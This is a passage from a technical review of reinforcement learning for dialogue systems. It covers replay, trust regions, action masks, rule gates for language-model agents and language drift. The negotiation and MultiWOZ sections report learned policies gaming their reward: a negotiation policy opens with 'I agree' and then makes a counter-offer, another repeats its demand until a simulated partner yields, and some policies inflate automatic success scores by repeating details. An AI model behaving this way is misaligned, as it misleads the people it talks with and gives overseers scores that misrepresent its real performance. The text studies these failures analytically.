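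The Cambridge policy began with imitation and had no such pessimistic estimates, so this exact mechanism doesn't apply to it. The remedy used by Zhou and colleagues might still help. They first run the pretrained policy unchanged for 5,000 steps, then train on the experience it collected. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also lists this kind of warm-up as a way to protect what a policy has already learnt. When training from scratch, the Cambridge group collected 192 conversations before the first update. If they did the same with the pretrained policy, an untrained value network is a more likely cause of the drop than a lack of fresh data.

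Wang, White and White (2025), in *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation*, found that many algorithms still either lose performance at the start of fine-tuning or learn very slowly. Their method increases exploration only as measured performance allows. The Cambridge system instead took random actions on 30% of turns at the start and reduced that share on a fixed schedule. If the tests left out these random actions, callers during training would have had a worse experience than the test results suggest.

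### Reusing old conversations

The first group of remedies aims to learn more from each conversation. Experience replay, which Fatemi and colleagues had used for their value network, can serve the policy network too. The complication is that an earlier version of the policy chose the stored actions. If μ is that earlier policy and π the current one, the *importance weight* corrects for the difference:

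ρ = π(a|b) / μ(a|b).

If the earlier policy made an offer with probability 0.3 and the current one would do so with probability 0.06, the stored offer counts for only 0.2 of its original weight. In the reverse case, it counts five times. The policy's update then becomes

Δθ = Σ ρ_t δ_t ∇ log π(a_t|b_t),

where θ stands for the network's weights and δ is the temporal-difference error.

Large importance weights make training unstable, especially in the value network's update, which multiplies the weights of successive turns. Eight turns with a weight of 1.5 each give a product of about 26. Su and colleagues therefore clipped every weight to between 0.8 and 1.0. Clipping keeps the updates steady but removes most of the correction. In the example above, the weight of 0.2 becomes 0.8 and the weight of 5 becomes 1, so the system treats an outdated conversation almost as if the current policy had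 produced it.

The algorithm the group drew on, from *Sample Efficient Actor-Critic with Experience Replay* (Wang, Bapst and colleagues, 2016), does this more carefully. It lowers weights to a limit c only when they exceed it, and adds a second term to make up for the reduction. With c = 5 and a weight of 20, the stored action counts five times. For the same action under the current policy, the second term uses the value network's estimate of the return, with a weight of (20 − 5)/20 = 0.75. The two terms add up to the right total on average if the estimate is accurate.

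When Weisz and colleagues used the full method for restaurant search, values of c from 1 to 20 gave similar final results. The number of training steps per new conversation mattered much more. One step worked well, ten kept performance poor throughout, and training diverged with 30 or more.

### Limiting each update

A second remedy restricts how far an update can move the policy. Both Su and colleagues and Wang and colleagues argue that a small learning rate isn't enough, because a rate low enough to prevent the occasional disastrous update makes all the others too slow. A *trust region* limits the change in the policy's behaviour instead, usually measured by the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* between the old probabilities p and the new ones q:

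KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log [p(a)/q(a)].

The KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. In the two Maluuba-style updates worked out earlier, the successful confirmation changed the action probabilities by a divergence of about 0.004, and the hang-up changed them by about 0.28. The hang-up's divergence was more than 70 times as large, although its error was less than ten times as large.

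TRACER, the trust-region algorithm in the 2017 paper, compares the policy with a running average of its past versions. If k is the gradient of the KL divergence from that average and Δθ the proposed update, TRACER finds the update g that is closest to Δθ while satisfying k·g ≤ ξ, where ξ is a small limit. The solution is

g = Δθ − max{(k·Δθ − ξ)/‖k‖², 0} k.

TRACER leaves the proposed update unchanged if it is within the limit. Otherwise, TRACER shortens it only in the direction that increases the divergence. For example, with Δθ = (0.5, 0.2), k = (1, 0) and ξ = 0.1, the update becomes (0.1, 0.2).

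The average weights θ_a follow the rule θ_a ← αθ_a + (1 − α)θ. The paper gives α as 0.02, which would make the average 98% current policy after every update. The current policy's divergence from the average would then be almost zero, and the limit on it would hardly ever apply. Weisz and colleagues, who used the same rule, needed an α of at least 0.95 for good results. A trust region with no effect would also be hard to reconcile with TRACER's advantage over the plain actor-critic method, so the two weights may be swapped in the 2017 paper.

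Even with the right setting, the average moves along with the policy, so a trust region limits how quickly the policy moves away from the demonstrations but not how far it eventually goes. When TRACER started from the supervised policy, it behaved much like the plain method, which suggests that the trust region alone did not remove the early drop.

### The natural gradient

The group's other algorithm, eNACER, changes the direction of the update. An ordinary gradient depends on how the network happens to represent its probabilities. The *natural gradient* corrects for this with the Fisher information matrix F, which measures how strongly each change in the weights affects the policy's behaviour:

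F = E[∇ log π · ∇ log πᵀ], Δθ = F⁻¹∇J.

For example, suppose a policy can either confirm or offer, and its single parameter is a raw score θ that determines the probability p of confirming. Suppose also that confirming earns 0.2 more than offering. The ordinary gradient is p(1 − p) × 0.2, which is 0.05 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.004 when p is 0.02, so a policy that has almost stopped confirming is very slow to start again. Dividing by F, which is p(1 − p) here, gives a natural gradient of 0.2 in both cases.

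Computing and inverting F for a large network is expensive. The 2016 system already used a shortcut, which eNACER combines with importance-weighted returns from old conversations. For each conversation n, it writes

Rⁿ = [Σ_t ∇ log π(a_t|b_t)] · w + C

and solves for w by least squares. Here Rⁿ is the conversation's return, C is a baseline, and the solution w is the natural gradient. Each conversation supplies one equation. A batch of 64 is few for a network with about 42,000 weights, and many different values of w would fit it equally well.

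When trained from scratch, eNACER performed about as well as the Gaussian process, and TRACER lagged behind both. The ranking changed when the researchers added demonstrations.

### Training on the demonstrations throughout

The remaining remedy continues the supervised training during the reinforcement stage. Su and colleagues stored the demonstrations in a separate pool that the system never overwrote, and drew 64 samples from it at each update, alongside 64 from its own conversations. The network then minimised a combined loss:

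L_all = −J + λ₁L + λ₂‖θ‖².

J is the expected return, L is the cross-entropy loss on the sampled demonstrations, and the last term discourages large weights. The researchers set λ₁ to 10 and λ₂ to 0.01.

The paper tested the plain actor-critic method with supervised training on the demonstrations beforehand, with demonstration replay during reinforcement learning, and with both. Replay alone sped up learning from scratch, and the combination gave the best result. The demonstrations improved TRACER similarly, and the paper judges TRACER the best overall choice because it starts well, learns quickly and has competitive final performance.

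eNACER gained less because its update comes from a least-squares fit to the returns, which leaves no loss function to which the supervised term could be added. The researchers tried a separate supervised update after each reinforcement update, but it brought no improvement. That left only supervised training beforehand. With it, eNACER started well but then learnt more slowly than it had from scratch. Su and colleagues again suggest a mismatch between the two sets of weights, and again this is untested.

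A weight of 10 on the demonstrations is very heavy. Suppose the demonstrator always confirms in some belief state. Let q be the policy's probability of making an offer there instead, and D the amount by which offering would increase the return. On average, the reward raises the raw score of "offer" by q(1 − q)D, while the demonstrations lower it by 10q. The researchers scaled returns to lie between −1 and 1, so D is at most 2 and the demonstrations always have the larger effect. This assumes that the two terms average over turns in the same way and cover this state equally often. Under these settings, reinforcement learning could mainly change what the policy does where the demonstrations are missing or inconsistent, which preserves the demonstrator's good habits but also its mistakes.

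Studies of robots suggest the same trade-off. In *Cal-QL* (2023), Nakamoto and colleagues generally saw slower improvement when a larger share of the training data was old. Zhou and colleagues found that old data prevented the initial collapse but slowed later learning.

The separate pool of demonstrations also matters. When imitation continues after the original data are gone, the imitation term copies the agent's own recent behaviour. In *Freeze, Don't Clone*, Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) found that this quickly erases what the agent learnt in pretraining and reduces the variety of its actions. Freezing the pretrained model worked substantially better. The Cambridge system avoided the problem with continued imitation because its supervised loss was always computed on the original demonstrations.

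### Later ways of using an expert

Later dialogue researchers tried other ways to use an expert in training. *Learning Dialog Policies from Weak Demonstrations* (Gordon-Hall, Gorinski and Cohen, 2020) describes an algorithm that fills the replay memory with an expert network's conversations before the new policy begins to act. The algorithm also retrains the expert on the expert's own actions that earned more than a set reward. The new policy then learns from both the expert's conversations and its own.

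Cordier, Urvoy and colleagues (2020), in *Diluted Near-Optimal Expert Demonstrations for Guiding Dialogue Stochastic Policy Optimisation*, class this algorithm with those that combine a supervised loss and a reinforcement loss. Their own method drops the supervised loss and uses a hand-written expert policy during the reinforcement stage. The expert supplied half of the training conversations in one version and chose half of the individual actions in the other. The system learnt from the resulting rewards as if it had chosen every action itself. The table gives the success rates for Cambridge restaurant search at semantic error rates of 0% and 30%. The later figures are averages over five tests between 6,000 and 10,000 training conversations.

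| Learning method | Expert's contribution | After 1,000 conversations (0% / 30% errors) | After 6,000–10,000 (0% / 30% errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network | None | 72.7% / 64.9% | 97.5% / 84.3% |
| Deep Q-network | Half the conversations | 93.4% / 82.8% | 98.3% / 85.4% |
| Deep Q-network | Half the actions | 98.1% / 83.0% | 98.9% / 85.5% |
| Actor-critic | None | 98.5% / 86.6% | 99.6% / 89.8% |
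| Actor-critic | Half the conversations | 99.1% / 81.6% | 99.6% / 89.4% |
| Actor-critic | Half the actions | 99.0% / 89.4% | 99.3% / 89.3% |

The expert helped the Q-network greatly at first, but most of that advantage later disappeared. The actor-critic method, which resembles TRACER, learnt so quickly alone that the expert added little, and at the higher error rate, using the expert's complete conversations reduced early success by 5 points. Results in two larger tasks were also mixed. For San Francisco restaurants at a 30% error rate, taking half the conversations from the expert raised the actor-critic method's later success from 72.7% to 78.2%, but taking half the actions from the expert lowered it to 71.0%.

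Demonstrations therefore seem most useful for protecting early users, and less reliable for improving the final policy. The expert in these experiments could also answer in any situation. It already succeeded 100% of the time on Cambridge restaurants without errors and 89.6% of the time with 30% errors, so a company that owned such a policy would have little reason to replace it for this task.

### Performance under noise

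In their 2017 paper, Su and colleagues also tested TRACER at different semantic error rates after 2,000 training conversations. Reinforcement learning improved on the supervised policy across a wide range of error rates, but at high error rates TRACER's success fell more steeply than the Gaussian process's. They suspected that deep networks handle uncertainty badly because they overfit. Their chart compares TRACER with a random policy and the supervised policy but omits the Gaussian process, so readers can't judge the size of the gap.

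In follow-up experiments, Weisz and colleagues trained policies at a 15% error rate and tested them at rates from 0% to 50%. Their improved actor-critic method came fairly close to the Gaussian process but remained consistently behind it when both chose from the same 15 general actions. The natural-gradient method from the 2016 system was far behind both. None of the policies did unusually well at 15%, which counts against the simplest version of the overfitting explanation, that the networks had adapted to one particular noise level.

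Part of the fall may come from the hand-written rules around the network. When a policy chooses a general action such as "offer", these rules fill in the details from the belief state, which is often wrong under noise. Weisz and colleagues also trained policies to choose among 1,035 fully specified actions, and these policies did better under noise than those that relied on the rules. The rules can't explain the Gaussian process's lead, however, because the Gaussian process policy used the same ones in the original comparison.

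Another possibility is that the networks needed a better measure of their own uncertainty. In *Uncertainty Estimates for Efficient Neural Network-based Dialogue Policy Optimisation*, Tegho, Budzianowski and Gašić (2017) tested five ways to estimate it, training at a 15% error rate and testing at 45%. The Gaussian process did best, followed closely by a network that stores a probability distribution for each weight. The other four methods did substantially worse, and an ordinary deep Q-network caught up only at the end of training. Uncertainty estimates can evidently help, but how much depends heavily on the method, and the averages come from only three runs.

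Gaussian processes don't always perform best under noise, either. In the PyDial benchmark (Casanueva, Budzianowski and colleagues, 2017, *A Benchmarking Environment for Reinforcement Learning Based Task Oriented Dialogue Management*), the Gaussian process led the natural-gradient method by 89.6% to 79.6% on Cambridge restaurants at a 30% error rate. On a larger laptop-shopping task, it trailed by 44.9% to 64.6%. Gaussian processes are also slow. With the 1,035 specified actions, Weisz and colleagues needed 8.63 days to run the Gaussian-process experiment and 6.45 hours to run the actor-critic one.

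## Microsoft's name dialler: action masks and repeated checks against the demonstrations

The Cambridge group mixed demonstrations into its updates, which made the policy more likely to follow them but didn't guarantee it. Williams and Zweig (2016), in *End-to-end LSTM-based dialog control optimized with supervised and reinforcement learning*, described a Microsoft system with two firmer controls. The developer writes code that rules out certain actions at each turn, and after every reinforcement update the system checks that the policy still reproduces all of the demonstrations. Williams, Asadi and Zweig (2017), in *Hybrid Code Networks*, refined the design and tried it on more tasks. Both controls work, but each covers fewer situations than a developer might assume.

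### One turn of "Call Jason"

The system places calls to people in Microsoft's employee directory. A contact may have a nickname and several phone numbers, so the system sometimes has to ask which person or number the user means. It chooses among 14 *action templates*, which are actions with blanks for details such as the name and phone type. Two are API calls, or commands to other software. One places the phone call, and the other selects a contact's phone type when the contact has only one.

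Suppose the user types "Call Jason". The system then goes through these steps:

1. An entity extractor marks "Jason" as a name.
2. The developer's code looks up the name and stores it for later turns. It reports that one person matches and that he has two types of phone.
3. A recurrent neural network receives these facts, the previous action and the list of permitted actions. It updates its internal memory of the conversation and outputs a probability for each template.
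4. The *action mask*, which also comes from the developer's code, sets the probabilities of forbidden actions to zero. The system rescales the others so that they add up to 1.
5. The system takes the most probable action in normal use. During reinforcement learning, it draws an action at random according to the probabilities.
6. The developer's code fills in the blanks, and the system displays the text or makes the API call.

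Here the system should ask whether the user wants Jason's mobile or work number. In one demonstration, the user replies by asking for Mike's office phone instead. The code replaces the stored name and adds the phone type, so the mask now permits a call. The system says that it is calling Michael Seltzer at work, then makes the API call that dials the number.

The network's memory replaces a hand-designed record of the conversation. When Williams and Zweig tried a network without memory, it couldn't reproduce all 21 demonstrations, because some turns had identical inputs but needed different actions depending on earlier turns. The system also has no belief state. The code keeps only the latest value for each detail, which is adequate for typed input but riskier with speech. If the speech recogniser gets a name wrong, the mask will permit a call to the wrong person, because it checks only that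 the system has a number to dial.

### The mask and the undefined logarithm

The 2016 mask permits any action whose blanks the code can fill. The table shows how the mask might work after "Call Jason", with invented probabilities for four of the templates and zero for the rest.

| Action | Network's probability | Mask | After multiplying | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask which type of phone | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
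| Ask for the person's full name | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Announce the call | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Place the call | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The permitted actions have a total probability of 0.50, so the system divides each by 0.50. It can no longer place the call, which had a 30% chance before. It can still ask for a full name, which is pointless when only one Jason matches but doesn't break the rule. (If the mask forbade everything, the system would have to divide by zero. The opening question, "How can I help you?", has no blanks and is always available, so this can't happen.)

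A mask also makes exploration much easier. If the mask left only six of the 14 actions at each turn, a random policy would produce a particular sequence of five actions about once in 7,800 attempts instead of once in 540,000. Williams and colleagues report that training slowed when they removed the mask, though they give no figures.

The zeros cause a problem in the reinforcement stage because the policy gradient contains the logarithm of a probability, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. The formula needs the logarithm only for the action the system took, which is never a masked one. But software often computes the logarithm for every action and then multiplies the unwanted ones by zero. Zero times minus infinity is also undefined, so a single masked action can invalidate the whole update. This is probably what went wrong, although the paper says only that the zeros made the logarithm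 undefined.

Williams and Zweig avoided taking the logarithm of zero by adding a small constant to every probability before the update. With a constant of 0.001, for example, the logarithm for a masked action is about −6.9, and multiplying that by zero gives zero.

Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, describe a neater method, which replaces the raw score of each forbidden action with a large negative number, such as −100 million, before the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The probabilities match those in the last column of the table, apart from a negligible rounding difference, and Huang and Ontañón prove that the resulting update is a correct policy gradient for the masked policy.

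If the system asks for the phone type, the pushes on the four raw scores are +0.20, −0.20, 0 and 0, before multiplication by the advantage. Without a mask they would be +0.60, −0.10, −0.20 and −0.30. Because the masked network gets no push away from forbidden actions, it may never learn to avoid them without the mask. Huang and Ontañón tested this by training agents to gather resources in a strategy game and then removing the mask. The average score fell from 40 to 33.5 on the smallest map and to 17.4 on the largest, where the agents made about 150 invalid selections per game. The agents still behaved sensibly some of the time, but a developer who needs a rule to hold has to keep the mask after training.

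Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, offer an explanation for why training without a mask goes badly. Each failed attempt at an invalid action lowers that action's score, and the network's shared weights carry the reduction over to situations where the action is valid. The effect is strongest for actions that are rarely valid. Their experiments used games, but placing a call in the dialler is also rarely valid. It becomes possible only near the end of a conversation, so an untrained policy would try it and fail many times before it could work.

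### Turns and whole conversations

Williams and Zweig wrote the 21 demonstrations themselves, each between 4 and 11 turns long, with a mean of 7.0. To measure how well the network generalised, they trained it on up to 20 demonstrations and tested it on a held-out one, repeating this for all 21. The network predicted 70% of turns correctly after training on one demonstration and over 90% after training on 20, but even then it got every turn right in only about half of the conversations.

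These two results are consistent. If the network has a 0.9 chance of being right at each turn and errors are independent, its chance of getting seven turns right is

0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48.

This is only an approximation, since conversations vary in length and errors may cluster. By this estimate, the network would need to be right on 99.3% of turns to get 95% of seven-turn conversations completely right.

Williams and colleagues found a much larger gap on a dataset derived from the restaurant calls that the Maluuba group had used. Different versions of their network predicted 53% to 56% of turns correctly but only 1.2% to 1.9% of whole conversations. These scores are low partly because the training and test calls came from systems with different policies, so even a perfect copy of the training policy would have differed from the test calls.

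Whole-conversation accuracy can understate the success rate, since a user may still reach the right person after the system asks an unnecessary question. It can also overstate it, because the restaurant test gave the network the recorded history at each turn, so the network never had to recover from its own mistakes.

The dialler's errors were fairly easy to find. In a test of 697 predicted actions, 15% were wrong, but among the 20 with the lowest confidence scores, 80% were wrong. A developer can therefore start by reviewing the lowest-scoring actions, then add corrected conversations to the demonstrations and retrain the network in under a second.

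Microsoft later built a tool around this way of working, and *Conversation Learner* (Shukla, Liden and colleagues, 2020) describes a test of it on customer-support transcripts. Human judges compared the tool's network with an existing rule-based system on 3,000 conversations. The network did better in 136 and worse in 115, a difference too small to show which was better. After the researchers added three to five corrected examples, it did better in 414 and worse in 24. However, they chose the corrections to address common problems in the transcripts, and they don't report whether they kept those transcripts out of the second comparison, so the improvement on new conversations could be smaller.

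### The check after every update

In the reinforcement stage, the dialler received a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. The discount factor was 0.95, so a successful conversation with T system turns had a return of 0.95^(T−1), which is 0.86 for four turns and 0.74 for seven. Training used no value network. After each conversation, the update compared the return with an estimate of the policy's recent average return and gave every action in the conversation the same credit or blame.

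Williams and colleagues point out that there is "no guarantee" that the policy with the highest reward will agree with the demonstrations. After every reinforcement update, the system therefore runs the network through all the demonstrations. If the network fails to reproduce them, the system applies supervised updates until it does, and then training continues. With 21 demonstrations and about 147 system actions, this takes very little time.

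In the dialler, the demonstrations have no further influence until the policy gets one wrong. This leaves reinforcement learning freer to change everything else than it was in the Cambridge system, where demonstration replay influenced every update, even when the policy was already following the demonstrator.

The papers don't define exactly what counts as reproducing a demonstration. The natural reading is that the demonstrated action must have the highest probability at every turn. A policy that gives it a probability of 0.51 and a bad alternative 0.49 would then pass. In normal use, this policy would always take the demonstrated action, but during reinforcement learning, when the system samples actions according to their probabilities, it would take the bad one about half the time. A mask gives forbidden actions zero probability, even during exploration.

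The check also covers only the histories in the demonstrations. Each history stands for many conversations, since the network chooses templates without names in them. In the 2017 reinforcement experiments, the network's input didn't include the user's words, so any contact with one match and two phone types looked the same as Jason. But if no demonstration includes a user who changes her mind twice, the check can't show how the policy will respond to one. In the earlier test, Williams and Zweig trained each network until it reproduced its training demonstrations perfectly, yet even with 20 of them it made at least one mistake in about half of the conversations left out of training.

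### Learning curves with 0 to 10 demonstrations

Williams and Zweig trained policies on 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 randomly chosen demonstrations, then on up to 10,000 conversations with a simulated user. At intervals they froze the policy and tested it on 500 more conversations. The simulated user could give a nickname, ignore a question, volunteer extra information or give up. The code for the simulated user ran to 314 lines, compared with 209 for the hand-written part of the dialler.

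Over 10 runs, the policies that started without demonstrations had a lower average completion rate and varied widely. In some runs, the policy never discovered certain sequences of actions within the 10,000 conversations. A few demonstrations made learning faster and the runs more alike. Williams and colleagues repeated the comparison over 100 runs and found that reinforcement learning alone could reach a good policy, but a handful of demonstrations made it much faster. Both papers show these results in graphs without listing the numbers.

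The variation between runs matters because a company will deploy the policy from only one run. An average completion rate of 80% could mean that every run reaches 80%, or that four runs in five reach 100% and the fifth reaches 0%. Demonstrations reduce the risk of getting a useless policy.

It is less clear how much of the benefit came from the better starting point, because the check kept returning the policy to its demonstrations throughout training, and neither paper reports a run with initial supervised training but no check. Training and testing also used the same simulated user.

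In another experiment, Williams and colleagues added the demonstrations one at a time, just before reinforcement conversations 0, 100, and so on up to 900. Learning still worked, so a developer who spots a mistake in a running system can write out the correct conversation, which the network must then learn at the next check. This is much easier than adjusting the reward, where a small change can affect behaviour in ways that are hard to predict.

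### When the demonstrations and the reward disagree

In one demonstration, the user asks for Frank's mobile number, but the directory lists only his work phone. The system explains this and asks whether to call the work number instead. Suppose that 80% of users would accept and that a refusal counts as an uncompleted task (the papers don't say how the simulator scores it). The extra question multiplies the return by 0.95, so asking gives an average return of 0.76 for every 0.80 from dialling the work number straight away. Dialling without asking always has the higher average return, because an unwanted call and a refusal both score zero.

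The mask probably wouldn't prevent this, because the code has Frank's name and can fill in his only phone type, so the demonstration is the only protection. Reinforcement learning would gradually raise the probability of dialling until the check failed, supervised training would restore the question, and the cycle would repeat. The policy could easily end up close to the 0.51 case above, where it asks in normal use but often dials without asking during further training.

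Williams and Zweig accept this conflict and treat the demonstrations as "authoritative", using reinforcement learning to improve the policy where the demonstrations give too little guidance. They contrast this with the hybrid method of Henderson and colleagues, which penalised departures from the data rather than forbidding them, because the conversations came from many systems with different policies. Requiring the policy to match the demonstrations makes sense when a developer has written 21 of them with care, but it also means that reinforcement learning can't remove a needless question that the developer included.

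If two demonstrations give different actions for the same history, no network can reproduce both, and the retraining would never finish. The same would happen if a demonstration contained an action that the mask forbids. The papers describe no limit on retraining in the reinforcement stage, so a developer would need to add one or check the demonstrations for contradictions first.

A bad mask is harder to notice than a bad demonstration, because the policy never tries the forbidden action and the developer can't see from the reward that it would have worked better. Stappert, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research*, used masks to impose human rules of thumb on industrial planning problems. The rules considerably improved the scheduling of a car paint shop, but the study found that overly restrictive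 masks can lower performance. Masks are safest for actions that are impossible or clearly unacceptable, such as dialling without a number. Rules about what usually works are better taught through demonstrations, which a developer can change more easily.

### Rules in code around language-model agents

An agent built on a large language model writes its replies and commands as text, so it usually has no short list of actions to multiply by a mask. Developers can instead check each command before it runs. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, did this for an airline customer-service agent in τ²-bench, a set of simulated tasks with written company rules. The booking software carries out any properly formed command, even one the rules forbid. In 78% of the agent's failures without these checks, the final database was wrong but no tool had reported an error.

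The researchers wrote four *gates*, short pieces of code that check a proposed command against the database and either allow it or reject it with a reason. One gate blocks the agent from cancelling a booking that isn't eligible under the fare rules. With a small, older model, GPT-4o-mini, the gates raised the success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and the gain was almost the same when the researchers repeated the test with three times as many trials. The share of tasks that the agent completed in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. The success rate of a newer model, GPT-5.2, also rose, from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers didn't repeat that test.

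Reddy and colleagues checked the commands each gate blocked against the correct solutions. The cancellation gate was right all 161 times, but the gate for baggage changes was right only 2 times out of 42, so it mostly blocked legitimate commands. The researchers also wrote and tested the gates on the same tasks, so new tasks might expose further errors.

Unlike a mask, a gate blocks an action after the agent has chosen it, so the agent must then find another way to proceed. On one task, the gate repeatedly blocked GPT-4o-mini, which failed all five attempts. A gate also makes little difference to an agent that seldom breaks the rules. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, found that a similar gate raised one model's success on the airline tasks from 39% to 54% but did not improve the success of a smaller model that rarely violated the policy.

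Writing the rules correctly can be difficult. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) used a language model to turn written company policies into gates. The model converted an instruction to authenticate the user before any action into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that performed the authentication, until authentication was complete. As a result, no conversation could get past the first step. The researchers added an automatic check that repairs or rejects such rules before the agent goes into use.

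## Negotiation and booking systems that lose normal language under reinforcement learning

In Microsoft's name dialler, the developer wrote every sentence, and reinforcement learning could change only which one the system chose. A badly trained dialler might ask the wrong question, but the question would still be in good English. When a system writes its own replies and its reward depends only on how the conversation ends, nothing in the reinforcement stage requires those replies to be in normal English. *Language drift* is the loss of normal, meaningful language as a policy learns to earn more reward.

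### Every word is an action

A word-level policy gives a probability to every word in its vocabulary, based on the conversation so far, c, and the words already in the reply. The probability of a whole reply is the product of these probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and the policy gradient becomes

∇J = E[ R · Σ_j ∇ log π(w_j | c, w_1, …, w_{j−1}) ],

where w_j is the j-th word and R is the return minus a baseline. In this simple form, all the words in a reply share one value of R. If a garbled reply happens to come before a good result, the update makes every word in it more likely, including the misplaced ones. Good grammar raises the reward only if it changes the outcome.

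Learning from scratch is even less practical here, because a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10²⁴ different eight-word replies, nearly all of them nonsense. Imitation teaches the policy ordinary English, but the policy can still lose it during reinforcement learning.

### Dividing books, hats and balls

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained networks at Facebook to negotiate in English. Two negotiators see the same five to seven books, hats and balls and must agree on who gets what. Each has private values for the items, totaling 10 points. Both score zero if they report different deals or give up, which they may do after 10 turns. In one example, the network valued the book at 6, the hat at 4 and the three balls at nothing, while its human partner valued the book at 3, the hat at 1 and each ball at 2. The network held out for the book and the hat and scored 10,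 and the human took the balls and scored 6.

The supervised stage used 5,808 conversations between paid workers, who reached a deal 80.1% of the time and scored 6.0 on average. After this stage, the network wrote fluently but gave in too easily. Lewis and colleagues then had it negotiate with another copy of itself. After each conversation, they credited the learner's words with the learner's score minus a running average of earlier scores. A discount of 0.95 per step gave more credit to later words. If a step is one word, as the paper's notation suggests, the first word of a typical 50-word conversation received about 8% of the credit given to the last.

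When both copies learnt at once, their messages diverged from human language. The paper doesn't analyse the cause, but two networks that learn together only have to adapt to each other. If one starts repeating a word and the other responds with a concession, training can reinforce the habit on both sides.

Lewis and colleagues therefore froze the partner at the end of its supervised stage. A frozen partner has learnt only from human conversations, so strange messages are less likely to get a useful response. They also made one supervised update on the human conversations after every four reinforcement updates. They don't report how much each measure contributed.

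With both in place, the policy's *perplexity* on human messages rose only from 5.47 to 5.86. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per word, so a value of 5.47 means the network is as uncertain as if it were choosing among about five and a half equally likely words. Lewis and colleagues note that a small rise may reflect different decisions about what to say rather than worse language.

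### The secret-language story

After the drift, Facebook's researchers changed the training because they wanted programs that could negotiate with people, and the research continued. Sneha (2017), in *How The Story Of Facebook "Shutting" Its AI*, reported a correction to this effect from Dhruv Batra, one of the paper's co-authors, after many news reports had suggested that the company acted out of fear. According to Fortune (2026), the Telegraph announced that Facebook had shut down robots that had invented their own language. WTOP's *No, Facebook did not shut down AI program for getting too smart* (2017) repeats Batra's technical explanation that the researchers had included no reward for speaking as a normal person would.

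Fortune gives "i i can i i i everything else" as the kind of message a program would write, and interprets it as an offer to take three items and leave the rest. Repeating a word may have been a way to express a number. But the 2017 paper contains no such transcript and no test of whether repeated words had a consistent meaning, so calling the output a language goes beyond the published evidence.

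### Scores against simulated and human partners

Lewis and colleagues tested four versions of the policy. Two used *look-ahead*, in which the policy drafted 10 candidate replies, simulated five continuations of each, and sent the reply with the highest average score. Each pair of scores in the table lists the policy's score first and its partner's second.

| Policy | Against the supervised network | Against people, all conversations | Deals reached with people | Against people, deals only |
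|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 5.4 / 5.5 | 4.7 / 5.8 | 76.5% | 6.2 / 7.6 |
| Reinforcement | 7.1 / 4.2 | 4.3 / 5.0 | 67.3% | 6.4 / 7.5 |
| Supervised, look-ahead | 7.3 / 5.1 | 5.2 / 5.4 | 72.1% | 7.1 / 7.4 |
| Reinforcement, look-ahead | 8.3 / 4.2 | 4.6 / 4.2 | 57.2% | 8.0 / 7.1 |

Reinforcement learning raised the agents' average score by 1.7 points against the kind of partner they had trained with, but lowered it by 0.4 against people. Lewis and colleagues claim that their reinforcement-trained agents outperformed the supervised ones in negotiations with humans, but without look-ahead this holds only for conversations that ended in a deal (6.4 against 6.2). Leaving out the failures favours a policy that drives people away. Look-ahead without reinforcement learning gave the best average score against people. The paper gives no margins of error, so the smaller differences may be noise.

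The policies trained or decoded to maximize reward tended to rephrase the same demand every turn. The simulated partner usually gave in, but people often preferred to walk away with nothing.

The version with both reinforcement learning and look-ahead also began some messages with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which frustrated its human partners. These messages were grammatical, but their opening words did not signal acceptance as they normally would. In the human conversations, such openings usually came near the end and rarely led to further bargaining. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the policy had learnt to associate these words with the partner's acceptance.

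A replication shows that the two safeguards can fail. Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019), in *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, trained a similar word-level policy with a fixed partner and the same four-to-one mix of updates. Its score rose from 3.75 to 7.61, but the number of different replies it used across 200 test scenarios fell from 109 to 5. The policy had learned to repeat its demand for the hat and the ball until the simulated partner agreed. The supervised updates didn't prevent this, and the fixed partner couldn't learn to resist.

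### Booking conversations and their automatic scores

In negotiation, the system has a partner who responds, but much of the later work on word-level training used *MultiWOZ*, a corpus of 10,438 recorded conversations in which one person plays a tourist and another plays a clerk at an information centre. *Causal-aware Safe Policy Improvement for Task-oriented dialogue* (Ramachandran, Hashimoto and Xiong, 2021) describes goals that cover up to five of seven services, such as booking a hotel and then a taxi.

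Researchers usually score a system on MultiWOZ without live users. They first replace names, times and numbers with placeholders, so "the train leaves at 9:15" becomes "the train leaves at [time]". *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success* (2021) explains the three standard scores. *Inform* measures whether the system offered a place or train that met the tourist's constraints. *Success* also requires that the system gave the details the tourist asked for, such as a phone number. *BLEU* measures how many short word sequences a reply shares with the human clerk's reply.

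The weakness is that the scoring program looks for the right placeholders anywhere in the system's replies and ignores grammar. Suppose a tourist wants three details, and the policy has an independent 85% chance of including each one. Its success rate is 0.85³, or 61%. If the policy lists the details again in a later reply, with the same independent chance of including each one, the probability that a given detail appears at least once is 1 − 0.15², or 97.75%, and the success rate rises to 93%. A policy can therefore raise its score by repeating details, even if the tourist can't understand the sentences.

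Zhao and colleagues trained directly on this success score, in four steps:

1. Pick a recorded conversation at random.
2. At each of the clerk's turns, generate a reply from the recorded history and the correct belief state.
3. Leave the history as it was, whatever the policy wrote.
4. Compute success from all the generated replies and update the policy.

Because of the third step, a confusing reply has no consequences. The tourist in the recording continues to answer the human clerk.

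### Latent actions

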